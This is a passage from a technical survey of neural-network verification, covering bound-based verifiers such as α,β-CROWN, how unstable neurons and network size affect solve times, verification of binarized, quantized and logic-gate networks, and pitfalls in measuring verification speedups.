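Verifiers based on linear bounds don't need an exact encoding. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how α,β-CROWN encloses each nonlinear function between two straight lines, then applies branch and bound to boxes of inputs. The lines fit more closely on smaller boxes, and a GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

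For tanh on [0, 2], the straight line between the endpoints lies up to 0.28 below the curve. Splitting the interval at 1 reduces this gap to at most 0.08 on the left half and 0.04 on the right. By contrast, a single split at zero makes a ReLU's relaxation exact on both sides.

A ReLU network needs only finitely many splits, while a smooth network's error keeps shrinking without reaching zero. The search on a smooth network still ends if the minimum margin is clearly positive, but it may never end if the margin is exactly zero, so "complete" has a weaker meaning for these networks.

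For networks with too many inputs to split, α,β-CROWN includes a method called GenBaB that extends branch-and-bound to general nonlinear functions.

The competition's vision transformer benchmark shows how much transformers must still be simplified for verification. One of its two networks has two layers and the other has three. Both have three attention heads per layer, at most 76,000 parameters, and batch normalisation in place of layer normalisation. The perturbation radius is only 1/255, and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 60%. The networks differ from the ReLU classifiers in too many ways to measure how much harder softmax makes verification.

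### Depth and looser bounds

Bounds become looser with depth because each layer adds its own error and passes on the errors of earlier layers. Suppose every neuron has 100 inputs with weights of ±0.1. If all the inputs are active, interval arithmetic makes the output interval 10 times as wide as the input intervals. But if the inputs vary independently, the standard deviation of their weighted sum is no larger than that of a single input. After three such layers, the intervals are 1,000 times as wide, although the typical variation has not grown. The true worst case lies between the two.

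Wider layers also make the intervals grow faster. With 400 inputs and weights of ±0.05, the standard deviation again stays the same, but the intervals grow by a factor of 20 per layer instead of 10.

Xiao and colleagues measured how much naive interval arithmetic overestimates the number of unstable neurons in their small MNIST networks, compared with the verifier's linear-programming bounds. The table shows their results.

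| Training | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1, control | 0% | 1.7% | 120.5% |
| ε = 0.1, RS loss | 0% | 0.9% | 128.5% |
| ε = 0.2, control | 0% | 0% | 84.0% |
| ε = 0.2, RS loss | 0% | 0% | 68.3% |
| ε = 0.3, control | 0% | 0.1% | 18.5% |
| ε = 0.3, RS loss | 0% | 0% | 12.2% |

The jump at the third layer reflects both depth and the number of inputs per neuron, which rises from 256 in the second layer to 1,568 in the fully connected third layer. The overestimate is much smaller at ε = 0.3, perhaps because training against larger perturbations keeps the absolute weights smaller.

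Depth also weakens incomplete verifiers. In the earlier comparison by Tjeng and colleagues, the distances these verifiers certified fell further short of the exact distances on deeper networks.

### Total neurons and unstable neurons

A larger network is not necessarily harder to search. Xiao and colleagues compare a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 need branching, to one with 200 ReLUs that all need branching. The larger network has at most 2¹⁰⁰ cases, compared with at most 2²⁰⁰ for the smaller one. Tjeng and colleagues had also found in earlier measurements that the total number of ReLUs predicts verification time poorly.

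But those networks differed in training as well as size. With the same training on a linear-programming bound, the larger of two networks was much slower:

| MNIST radius | ReLUs | Test error | Not proved robust | Time per image (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,804 | 1.89% | 4.38% | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 48,064 | 1.19% | 2.74% | 46.3 |
| 0.3 | 4,804 | 11.40% | 25.79% | 5.1 |
| 0.3 | 48,064 | 11.16% | 24.19% | 98.8 |

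Using ten times as many ReLUs raised verified accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points at each radius but made verification 13 to 19 times slower. At ε = 0.1, the solver searched very little on the larger network, so most of the extra time probably went to computing bounds and solving larger linear programs.

### The larger networks of Xiao and colleagues

Xiao and colleagues also trained this larger architecture with RS loss. It has four convolutional layers of 32, 32, 64 and 64 filters and two fully connected layers of 512 neurons. They used naive interval bounds at this size, so the fairest comparison is with their small networks trained with naive bounds.

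| Setting | Network | Unstable neurons | Solve time (s) | Build time (s) | Test accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 158 | 0.96 | 4.8 | 98.53% | 94.32% |
| | large | 120 | 0.27 | 156.7 | 98.95% | 95.60% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | small | 217 | 8.50 | 4.7 | 98.08% | 85.54% |
| | large | 133 | 2.93 | 171.1 | 98.21% | 89.10% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small | 179 | 6.43 | 4.0 | 97.06% | 76.70% |
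| | large | 251 | 37.45 | 166.4 | 97.54% | 59.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small | 170 | 6.30 | 47.1 | 57.83% | 44.44% |
| | large | 197 | 29.88 | 336.0 | 61.41% | 41.40% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | small | 278 | 33.63 | 23.7 | 46.19% | 18.90% |
| | large | 247 | 20.14 | 401.7 | 42.81% | 19.80% |

In all five settings, the network with fewer unstable neurons, whether small or large, had the shorter solve time and the higher verified accuracy. This strongly supports counting unstable neurons rather than all neurons, although the large networks' results cover only the first 1,000 test images.

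A network with fewer unstable neurons isn't always faster to solve. The small MNIST network trained with improved bounds at ε = 0.1 had only 101 unstable neurons, but its solve time was 0.49 seconds, compared with 0.27 seconds for the large network.

At ε = 0.3, the large network's verified accuracy was 21 points below the 80.68% of the small network trained with improved bounds. Looser training bounds explain only part of this gap, since switching to naive bounds lowered the small network's verified accuracy by 4 points. Most of the gap comes from timeouts, which left 24.1% of images undecided for the large network. The verifier found counterexamples for 16.3% of the large network's images, slightly fewer than the 18.3% for the small network, so the large network may be at least as robust.

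Including build time reverses the result at ε = 0.1. The large network took 157 seconds per image in total, and the small one with improved bounds took 5.5 seconds. Verifying the large network on all 10,000 test images would have taken about 18 days. So with this verifier, a larger stable network is worthwhile only if it saves more search time than the extra time needed to build its MILP.

That extra time depends heavily on the verifier. Liu and colleagues trained a network of about the same size with NBC. On this network at ε = 0.1, α,β-CROWN, which computes its bounds without linear programs, took an average of only 3.9 seconds per image, excluding images with a counterexample.

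### Wider networks in 2026

Network size still matters for current GPU verifiers. Ladner and colleagues describe pairs of seven-layer convolutional networks, one standard and one wider, trained with a certified method called MTL-IBP. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images.

| Dataset, ε | Network | Test accuracy | Verified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
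| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The standard network's verified accuracy of 66.04% at 2/255 is about four points higher than the best IBP-R result from 2022. Widening the network raised test accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered verified accuracy by 5.8. Timeouts rose by 7.8 points, so the wide network could be just as robust but harder to verify. Its timeouts alone took more than 16 days of computation. At 8/255, width made almost no difference to timeouts, so its effect also depends on the radius and the training.

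The verifier's settings could also account for part of the gap. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses α,β-CROWN's standard configuration throughout, because tuned settings might favour one architecture or training method. Ladner and colleagues also report results with the standard configuration, so the verifier might reach a result on more of the wide network's images with settings chosen for that network.

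### Networks small enough to verify

Small networks are practical when the input is a few measurements rather than an image. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 collision-avoidance networks from the Reluplex study, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. Four of the ten standard properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which gives 186 queries.

Although these networks are small, they were not easy to verify at first. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. Many of the properties cover large regions of the input space, where few neurons are stable, but because the networks have only five inputs, a verifier can split the input region directly. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per query.

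Learned controllers are another natural case, since they often have to run on hardware with little memory and respond within milliseconds or even microseconds. Schwan and colleagues study networks that imitate model predictive control, which chooses each action by solving an optimisation problem. Their example is a DC–DC power converter. The predictive controller can also be encoded as a MILP, with one 0/1 variable for each inequality in its optimisation problem, so a single MILP can compute the largest difference between its output and the network's. If the original controller tolerates disturbances at least that large, the network also keeps the system stable.

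The competition's quadrotor benchmark, whose controller comes from the Lyapunov training described earlier, has 275 parameters and six inputs. A benchmark of safety certificates for control systems has between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, and its properties cover the entire state space.

A small network can also take its input from a large one. In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden ReLUs uses the list to decide, for example, whether the sentence asks if the user is talking to a robot. The verifier checks only the classifier, on a box that contains the lists for many rewordings of a sentence. This keeps the query small, but the proof does not cover rewordings whose lists fall outside the box.

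### Searching for an architecture

Designers can also consider verification time when they choose an architecture. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) does this with R4V, a tool that removes layers from a network. One case study started with DAVE-2, a network that steers a car from camera images. It used binary search to choose how many layers to drop, based on each candidate's error and its verification time with the verifier Neurify.

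Removing an additional fully connected layer from one candidate made verification 3.6 times faster, and Neurify proved all the properties. Another candidate was 6.3 times faster to verify, with a mean squared error of 0.008 relative to the original network. These gains come from architecture alone, but they were measured on one network with one older verifier. The search also needs a verification run for every candidate, so it becomes slow when the candidates are hard to verify. Counting unstable neurons first could rule out some of the worst candidates, though the results above show that the count does not always reflect differences in build time.

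## Binarized, quantized and logic-gate networks

In a binarized neural network, every weight and hidden activation is −1 or +1, whereas the networks discussed so far compute with real numbers. Engineers use these networks on small devices because each weight takes one bit of memory and bit operations replace most multiplications. A verifier can translate the whole network exactly into Boolean logic. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2018) presents such a translation as the first exact Boolean representation of a deep network.

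### A neuron as a counting rule

Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, work through a neuron with three inputs, each −1 or +1, and the weights 1, −1 and 1. After batch normalisation, the neuron is on exactly when

x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 0.

Each of the three terms is −1 or +1, so the sum is at least zero when two or more of them are +1. If X₁ stands for the statement "x₁ is +1", and X₂ and X₃ are defined likewise, the neuron is on exactly when at least two of X₁, not-X₂ and X₃ are true. These are literals, meaning Boolean variables or their negations, and a rule that at least k of n literals are true is a cardinality constraint. The bias and the batch normalisation determine k. For the input (+1, +1, −1), X₁ is the only one of the three literals that is true, so the neuron is off.

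A Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of its literals to be true. The example needs six clauses. Three ensure that every pair of literals contains a true one if the neuron is on, and three ensure that no pair is entirely true if it is off. Listing clauses this way soon becomes impossible, since a neuron that needs 50 of 100 literals to be true would take about 10²⁹ of them. Encoders therefore add variables that keep a running count. For a neuron that needs k of n literals, the number of added variables grows roughly as n times k, so training can target both n and k.

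To check robustness, the verifier combines three conditions in one formula: the input is allowed, each neuron's value follows from its inputs, and some wrong class scores higher than the correct one. An assignment that satisfies the formula is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the network is robust at that image. The solver picks a variable, guesses its value and works out the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the guesses responsible. These clauses carry information between branches, as the cutting planes described earlier do.

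How much the solver can deduce depends on whether the neuron's output is known. If the neuron in the example is on and X₁ is false, the other two literals must be true. If the output is still unknown, the solver can deduce nothing from X₁ being false. Nearly all the constraints in a network have an unknown output at first, so, as Narodytska and colleagues point out, the solver often has to guess many values before it finds a contradiction.

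### Sparse weights and stable signs

Narodytska and her co-authors set small weights to zero on every forward pass during training, which makes the weights ternary (−1, 0 or +1) and shortens the constraints. They also tested an ℓ1 penalty and adapted RS loss to stabilise the signs of the neurons, since a neuron with a known sign needs no constraint.

The networks have four hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons. MNISTBG is a harder version of MNIST with backgrounds behind the digits. The last column gives the average number of Boolean variables per MNIST problem at a perturbation radius of 5, apparently measured in grey levels out of 255.

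| Training | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | MNISTBG accuracy | Nonzero parameters (MNIST) | Variables (MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary binarized | 96.5% | 82.1% | 74.3% | 623,000 | – |
| ternary | 96.4% | 84.1% | 78.2% | 32,000 | 63,000 |
| ternary + stable signs | 95.9% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 32,000 | 42,000 |
| ternary + ℓ1 | 96.0% | 83.7% | 78.4% | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| ternary + ℓ1 + stable signs | 95.2% | 82.9% | 80.0% | 20,000 | 11,000 |

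Ternary weights made the largest difference. The SAT solver ran out of time or memory on more than 70% of the problems for the ordinary networks. For the sparse networks, it solved at least 95% within 100 seconds in all but one case. Accuracy fell by 0.1 points on MNIST and rose on the other two datasets. Stabilising the signs made solving another three to six times faster. A commercial MILP solver was slower than the SAT solver and also failed on most problems for the ordinary networks. It mostly benefited from the same changes.

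Stabilising the signs may have sped up verification partly by making the networks less robust, which would make counterexamples easier for the solver to find. On the MNIST networks with an ℓ1 penalty, stabilisation raised the number of successful attacks at radius 5 from 13 to 43 out of 100.

### Balanced sparsity and low thresholds

In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) verified convolutional networks and found that ternary training distributes zeros poorly across layers. On a small MNIST network, it set 84% of the weights in the large fully connected layer to zero, but only 16% in the first convolutional layer. The two convolutional layers hold only about 5% of the weights, so they hardly affect the overall proportion of zeros. But the network applies each first-layer filter at 196 positions, so each nonzero weight there appears in 196 constraints.

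Their remedy, BinMask, gives each weight a second trainable number that determines only whether the weight is zero. Training pushes these numbers down independently of the weights' signs. The first layer became 91% sparse, while total sparsity rose only from 81% to 84%. Mean solve time fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, and test accuracy fell from 97.59% to 97.35%.

Larger networks also needed lower thresholds. Jia and Rinard write each constraint as "at most b literals are true" and add the penalty

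η · max(b − 5, 0)

for each neuron. A small b shortens the encoding and lets the solver settle the neuron's output after it has found only a few true literals. It also makes the output more predictable. If 20 literals were independent coin flips, "at most 10 are true" would hold 59% of the time, but "at most 2 are true" would hold only 0.02% of the time. A neuron with such a low threshold is almost constant, which makes it similar to a stable ReLU.

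They also modified the solver MiniSat to handle cardinality constraints directly. The new version, MiniSatCS, keeps a count of the known literals in each constraint, so it needs no extra counting variables. The table shows the separate effects of training and solver on the larger MNIST network, which they trained against perturbations of 0.3. It covers 40 images, with a time limit of one hour per image.

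| Training | Solver | Solve time (mean, s) | Timeouts | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ternary | MiniSatCS | 2,828 | 78% | 96.89% |
| BinMask | MiniSatCS | 2,443 | 65% | 98.88% |
| BinMask + threshold penalty | MiniSat | 0.242 | 0% | 96.26% |
| | RoundingSat | 0.088 | 0% | |
| | MiniSatCS | 0.005 | 0% | |

Most of the speedup came from training. With the same solver, the threshold penalty made verification at least 400,000 times faster. The modified solver was 48 times faster than MiniSat and 18 times faster than RoundingSat, an existing solver that also handles such constraints directly. The penalty lowered test accuracy by 2.6 points here. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, even the weakest penalty lowered test accuracy from 53.91% to 40.80%, though accuracy under attack rose from 15.32% to 27.06%.

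### Attacks on binarized networks

The sign functions in a binarized network give adversarial training no usable gradient, the same problem that the sign test posed for RS loss. The usual solution is to treat the sign as a simple function, such as the identity, when computing gradients. Using a common version of this method, Jia and Rinard trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 22.79% of images correctly under attack at 8/255. Verification showed that only 11.13% of images were robust, because the attack had missed counterexamples for about half of those that seemed robust.

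They replaced the gradient of the sign function with the gradient of a tanh curve and adjusted the curve's steepness at every epoch to make the attack as strong as possible. This raised verified accuracy to 20.08%. For the last ten epochs, they also used the verifier to search for counterexamples wherever the attack failed and trained on the ones it found, which raised verified accuracy to 22.55%. Running a complete verifier during training is too slow for most other methods.

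### Accuracy beside ReLU networks

Jia and Rinard compared their networks with the RS networks of Xiao and colleagues, which have the same architectures apart from the binarization. The times include building the problem.

| Setting | Size | Time, binarized (s) | Time, ReLU (s) | Test accuracy, binarized | Test accuracy, ReLU | Verified, binarized | Verified, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
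| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 0.016 | 5.5 | 97.44% | 98.68% | 89.29% | 94.33% |
| | large | 0.112 | 157 | 97.46% | 98.95% | 91.68% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small | 0.015 | 7.1 | 94.31% | 97.33% | 66.42% | 80.68% |
| | large | 0.118 | 204 | 96.36% | 97.54% | 77.59% | 59.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small | 0.027 | 66 | 46.58% | 61.12% | 26.13% | 45.93% |
| | large | 0.175 | 366 | 47.35% | 61.41% | 30.49% | 41.4% |
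| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | small | 0.033 | 61 | 37.75% | 40.45% | 18.93% | 20.27% |
| | large | 0.178 | 422 | 35.00% | 42.81% | 22.55% | 19.8% |

Verification was 338 to 2,441 times faster. Jia and Rinard copied the ReLU times from the 2018 study, so hardware differences affect the exact ratios but can hardly explain speedups this large.

They also describe verified accuracy as comparable in most cases, which is too generous. The binarized networks were 4 to 20 points behind the ReLU networks in five of the eight rows and close in one. They were ahead only for the large networks at the two larger radii, where timeouts had lowered the ReLU networks' verified accuracy. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the small ReLU network still beat both binarized ones. The gap with COLT, which dates from the same year as the binarized networks, is wider. At radius 2/255, the better binarized network was about 31 points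 behind the COLT networks that De Palma and colleagues retrained, in both test and verified accuracy.

Binarization itself seems to cause part of the accuracy loss. Even without adversarial training, the small binarized CIFAR-10 network reached only 55.22% test accuracy, 9 points below Xiao's adversarially trained control network for 2/255, which has the same layers. The loss is smaller on easy data. The large binarized MNIST network reached 98.94% test accuracy before the threshold penalty. A mixed design might recover some accuracy, and *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extended Marabou to networks that combine binarized and ordinary parts.

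Some of the speed comes from rounding the input pixels, not from binary weights. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, Jia and Rinard round in steps of 0.61, which leaves each pixel at most three levels. At ε = 0.3, a perturbation can move a pixel between at most two of these levels, and it cannot change the level of a black pixel. Most of an MNIST image is black, so the solver has far fewer inputs to consider. A ReLU network could use the same rounding, but the comparison does not include one that does.

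### Integer networks with several bits

Most quantized networks in use have weights and activations of several bits, often eight. Such a network multiplies and adds integers, drops the lowest bits of the sum and clips the result to the available range. With 8-bit activations and a shift of four bits, a neuron outputs

y = max(0, min(255, ⌊z/16⌋)).

An 8-bit network is harder for a solver than either a binarized network or a real-valued ReLU network. A one-bit activation has two levels and a ReLU has two linear pieces, but an 8-bit activation has 256 levels. Fixing the state of every ReLU leaves only a linear program, whereas fixing which integer neurons are clipped still leaves the rounding, which requires a search over whole numbers. Moving from real numbers to 8 bits can therefore make verification harder, even though the network needs less memory. Once a network is quantized, using fewer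 bits helps. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) cites earlier work in which removing the lowest bit of every variable halved the solver's average runtime.

Henzinger et al. prove that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers generally believe, but have not proved, that its hardest problems are harder than NP-complete ones such as ReLU verification.

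The proof starts from logical formulas such as "for every a there is a b such that …". To check one, it is enough to know which b to choose for each a, and a truth table can list these choices. The proof stores each table in the bits of a single neuron. With k "for every" variables, the table has 2ᵏ entries and the neuron needs as many bits. The problem statement stays short because it gives this width as a binary number, so a width of about a billion bits takes just 31 binary digits.

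No real network has such neurons. If every number is 8 bits wide, a counterexample is short and easy to check, so the problem is in NP, like ReLU verification. The proof also relies on properties that apply logical operations to whole strings of bits, and Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that this logic is more expressive than ordinary robustness properties require. The staircase better explains why 8-bit networks are hard in practice.

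The experiments used a fully connected 6-bit network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. On MNIST, the improved encoding raised the number of solved problems from 115 to 318 out of 391, and the median time on solved problems fell from 2,798 to 5 seconds with the same SAT solver. Nearly all of the gain came from interval bounds, which identify stable neurons (those that can never be clipped or are always zero), so stable neurons matter for quantized networks too. Without the bounds, the verifier solved only 107 problems.

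### Training with rounding

They trained this network with quantization-aware training, which rounds during the forward pass so that the weights adapt to the rounding. Its usual purpose is accuracy, and they did not test whether it makes verification easier.

Lechner and colleagues (2023) combined quantization-aware training with interval bounds to train certifiably robust networks. Interval arithmetic suits integer networks because rounding and clipping never reverse the order of two numbers, so they only need to be applied to the ends of the interval. In the 8-bit example, bounds of [37, 90] on z become [2, 5], while bounds of [33, 46] become [2, 2], which makes the neuron constant and lets the solver treat it as a number. A ReLU with bounds of [33, 46] would be stable, but its output would still vary. Training that narrows the bounds could therefore, in principle, simplify an integer network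 more than a ReLU network.

### Logic-gate networks

Each neuron in a logic-gate network is a gate that takes two bits and applies one of the 16 possible Boolean functions, such as AND or XOR, instead of multiplying inputs by weights. The connections are random and fixed. During training, each gate is a weighted mixture of smooth versions of all 16 functions, and after training it keeps just one. The last layer has a block of gates for each class, and the network predicts the class whose block has the most gates outputting 1.

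A logic-gate network translates into a small formula. An AND gate takes three clauses, whereas a binarized neuron may require counting over hundreds of inputs. In a logic-gate network, only the final vote requires counting.

*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu et al., 2025) verifies global properties, which cover all pairs of inputs rather than only the inputs near one image. Its fairness property concerns two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute such as gender. If the network classifies one of them with confidence above κ, where confidence is the winning class's share of all votes, it must assign the other to the same class. The formula contains two copies of the network, one for each person, and a binary search finds the lowest κ for which the property holds.

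The experiments used networks of three layers with 50 to 300 gates each on five tabular datasets, and each search was limited to eight hours. All fairness searches for gender and ethnicity finished, except that only one did for German Credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer. For two example networks, each query took less than 10 seconds. On Adult, which contains census records, enlarging the last layer increased solving time much more than enlarging the earlier layers, so counting the votes is probably the main difficulty. Enlarging the last layer also improved accuracy more, with 83.4% for 300 gates in that layer compared with 82.6% for the best network with 150.

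Kresse and colleagues found accuracies similar to or higher than those of ordinary networks in earlier fairness studies. They did not compare speeds directly because they could not reproduce the times from the closest earlier study. In the robustness experiments on Adult, no input reached the required confidence when four or five bits of each numerical feature could change, so the guarantee covered no inputs. Other researchers have trained logic-gate networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but Kresse and colleagues leave verifying complex image classifiers to future work.

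### Integer programming for binarized networks

*On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) improves the verifier instead of the training. A binarized network also has a big-M encoding, but its linear relaxation is very loose. Suppose neuron y₁ is on when at least two of a, b and c are true, and neuron y₂ is on when at least two of them are false. Exactly one of the two neurons is on for any input. But if the relaxation sets a, b and c to ½, each neuron can reach 0.75, for a total of 1.5. Adding the constraint y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 rules this out.

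Their method goes through the network layer by layer. It first fixes neurons that cannot change and then looks for pairs like this one. It also covers all nine wrong classes with one program instead of nine. They tested it on nine MNIST networks with two to four hidden layers and test accuracies between 92.5% and 97.7%. The perturbation radius limited the sum of the changes to all pixels.

| Method | Mean time (s) | Solved, of 445 | Nodes explored (mean) |
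|---|---|---|---|
| one program for all classes | 211.7 | 376 | 9,228 |
| + fixed neurons | 40.6 | 388 | 78 |
| + constraints on pairs | 25.5 | 431 | 7.3 |

The means are geometric and count each unsolved problem as one hour. The roughly eightfold speedup comes entirely from the formulation, since Kim and Luedtke trained the networks in the usual way. Pairs helped most on the deeper networks. The method is still thousands of times slower than Jia and Rinard's, which takes milliseconds, though the perturbations and networks differ. Training that makes neurons constant or keeps constraints short might speed up this method too, but Kim and Luedtke did not test it.

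### Proofs about the deployed network

Verifiers for ReLU networks usually ignore rounding errors, so their proofs apply to an idealised network. A SAT solver can check the exact integer operations that a device performs. This matters most for networks quantized after training, because a property that holds for the original network can fail for the quantized one. The proof must then cover the quantized version, including how it rounds its inputs.

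Boolean encodings also allow more detailed questions, such as what share of the allowed perturbations fool a network. Narodytska and her co-authors estimated this share with an approximate counting tool. On MNIST images with at least one counterexample at radius 5, the average share was 4 to 7%, depending on how the network was trained. Across the three datasets, the tool handled about 80% of such images within ten minutes per image. The researchers know of no comparable efficient counting tool for integer programs.

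## How speedups and accuracy costs are measured

The speedups in the preceding sections range from less than twofold to several hundred thousandfold. Much of this spread comes from the choice of baseline, the time limit and how each study averages its results.

### Time limits

Suppose a verifier needs 1 second for each of nine inputs and 10,000 seconds for a tenth. Training the network with a new method cuts the tenth input's time to 100 seconds and leaves the others unchanged. The mean falls from 1,000.9 to 10.9 seconds, a 92-fold speedup. With a limit of 120 seconds per input, the verifier times out on the tenth input for the original network, and the measured speedup depends on how the researchers handle that timeout.

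| Measure | Original network (s) | New network (s) | Apparent speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, no limit | 1,000.9 | 10.9 | 92 |
| Mean, timeout counted as 120 s | 12.9 | 10.9 | 1.2 |
| Mean, timeout counted as 240 s | 24.9 | 10.9 | 2.3 |
| Mean, timeout left out | 1.0 | 10.9 | 0.09 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A common convention, PAR2, counts a timeout as twice the time limit. Leaving timeouts out gives the worst result here, making the new network look eleven times slower because the verifier can now finish the hardest input.

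Averaging time over only the solved queries can make a verifier look slower because it solves more of them. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* tests a new way of computing Marabou's initial bounds. On one leaky ReLU network, ordinary Marabou solved 26 of 36 queries in an average of 16 seconds, while the new version solved 29 in an average of 1,321 seconds. The three extra queries could account for this more than 80-fold difference. If 26 of the new version's queries also took 16 seconds each, the other three averaged about 12,600 seconds, within the 14,100-second limit. Counting every unsolved query as 14,100 seconds makes the two averages almost equal, at about 3,800 seconds for the new version and 3,900 for the old.

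The same paper reports a 17% reduction in average time over all its networks, again counting only solved queries. The new version solved 301 of 344 queries, and the old version solved 202. If each unsolved query is counted as taking the full time limit, the reduction is 63%.

A cactus plot avoids having to choose an average by showing how many problems a verifier solves within each time limit, up to the longest tested. In the ten-input example, both curves reach nine problems at 1 second. The new network's curve reaches ten at 100 seconds, while the original's would reach ten at 10,000 seconds. Davis and colleagues use such plots to compare branching rules.

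If timeouts are counted at the time limit and only the baseline network times out, the ratio of mean verification times is a lower bound on the true speedup. If both networks time out, the true speedup could be larger or smaller than this ratio.

### Time left out of the measurement

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, RS loss cut solve time 13-fold but cut total time, which includes build time, only threefold. If build time had stayed at the control network's 9.61 seconds, even instant solving would have cut total time only 1.7-fold.

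Startup time similarly makes speedups on short queries look smaller. If a verifier takes 5 seconds to load, cutting the solving time from 10 seconds to 1 reduces the measured time from 15 seconds to 6, so a tenfold speedup looks like a 2.5-fold one. The organisers of VNN-COMP measure each tool's startup time on trivial networks and adjust its time limits to account for it, as Ladner and colleagues describe.

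Extra training time matters when there are few queries. If a method adds an hour of training and saves 10 seconds per query, it saves time overall only after 360 queries. Verifying a full test set of 10,000 images easily passes that number, but verifying a controller once may not. For the six-input quadrotor, for example, faster verification did not make up for the longer training.

### Counterexamples counted as solved problems

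VNN-COMP gives a verifier 10 points for a correct proof and 10 for a valid counterexample. This scoring is reasonable for comparing verifiers on the same networks. It can be misleading for comparing two networks, because a verifier can stop at the first counterexample but must cover the whole region to complete a proof.

Suppose each proof takes 60 seconds and each counterexample takes 1 second. A network with 50 proofs and 50 counterexamples then averages 30.5 seconds per image. A network with 10 proofs and 90 counterexamples averages 6.9 seconds, so it appears more than four times faster to verify, although no proof became faster and the network is much less robust.

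Some verifiers increase this difference. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, present Oliva, which first explores the subproblems that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. They report speedups of up to 25 times on MNIST and 80 times on CIFAR-10, and the method is particularly efficient on false properties. If a property is true, Oliva must still resolve every subproblem, so changing their order saves little.

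### Unequal accuracy and robustness

The RS network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 was easier to verify than its control, but its test accuracy was 10 points lower. This comparison doesn't show how much of the speedup would remain at the control's accuracy. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their networks to similar accuracies to avoid this problem. Another solution is to train networks with different penalty weights and plot verification time against accuracy, which allows comparison at any accuracy both methods reach.

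Equal test accuracy does not guarantee equal robustness. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, two networks both had 75.0% test accuracy, but one had more than twice the other's accuracy under attack. A more robust network tends to have larger margins, so a verifier can prove robustness with looser bounds even if no more neurons are stable. The user still benefits from the speedup, but it is then weak evidence that stabilizing neurons makes verification faster.

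A fair comparison should therefore report the following for both networks:

- Test accuracy and accuracy under a strong attack, with test accuracy matched as closely as possible.
- Proofs, counterexamples and timeouts as separate counts, on the same inputs.
- Total time per query, including build time, together with the time limit and the treatment of timeouts.
- Training time, the spread between random seeds, and the number of settings tried before choosing the reported one.
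- Results from more than one verifier, with equal effort spent on tuning each network's verification.

The last point matters because verifiers have different strengths. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* finds that they tend to complement one another rather than one consistently leading. In the 2022 competition's category for fully connected networks, the verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many problems that the other did not. A speedup measured with one verifier may therefore mostly reflect how well the training method suits that verifier.

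### Choosing problems of the right difficulty

A benchmark full of easy problems can hide a real improvement. Xu and colleagues found that 1,156 of the 1,288 problems in VNN-COMP 2022, about 90%, could be solved within 30 seconds. Nearly all the solved problems needed only a coarse bound or an adversarial attack. Making neurons stable saves little time on such problems because they require no splits.

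Xu and colleagues chose harder problems by varying the perturbation radius. At a radius of zero, robustness is trivial, and at a radius that covers the whole input domain, only a network with a constant output is robust. Verifiers solve problems near both extremes quickly. The difficult problems lie in between, roughly where proofs and counterexamples are equally common. Xu and colleagues located this crossover point using the verifier that solved the most problems, then chose five radii around it. On the two-layer MNIST network, the crossover for MN-BaB was at a radius of 0.018.

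This is a good way to test verifiers. To compare networks, it would be better to locate the crossover separately for each network, or to test both over a wide range of radii, because training can move the crossover.

The measured speedup also depends on the baseline network. Xu and colleagues looked for small and medium-sized networks that force a verifier to search, and earlier analysis had shown that small networks with weak regularisation do this. Such networks leave a lot of room for improvement, since even an ℓ1 penalty would make them easier to verify.

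A benchmark's mix of easy and hard problems can determine whether a change looks like a speedup or a slowdown. Davis and colleagues tested their more careful branching rule on one easy and one hard query in Marabou. It slowed the easy query from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, because choosing the splits took most of the time, but cut the hard one from 538 to 66 seconds.

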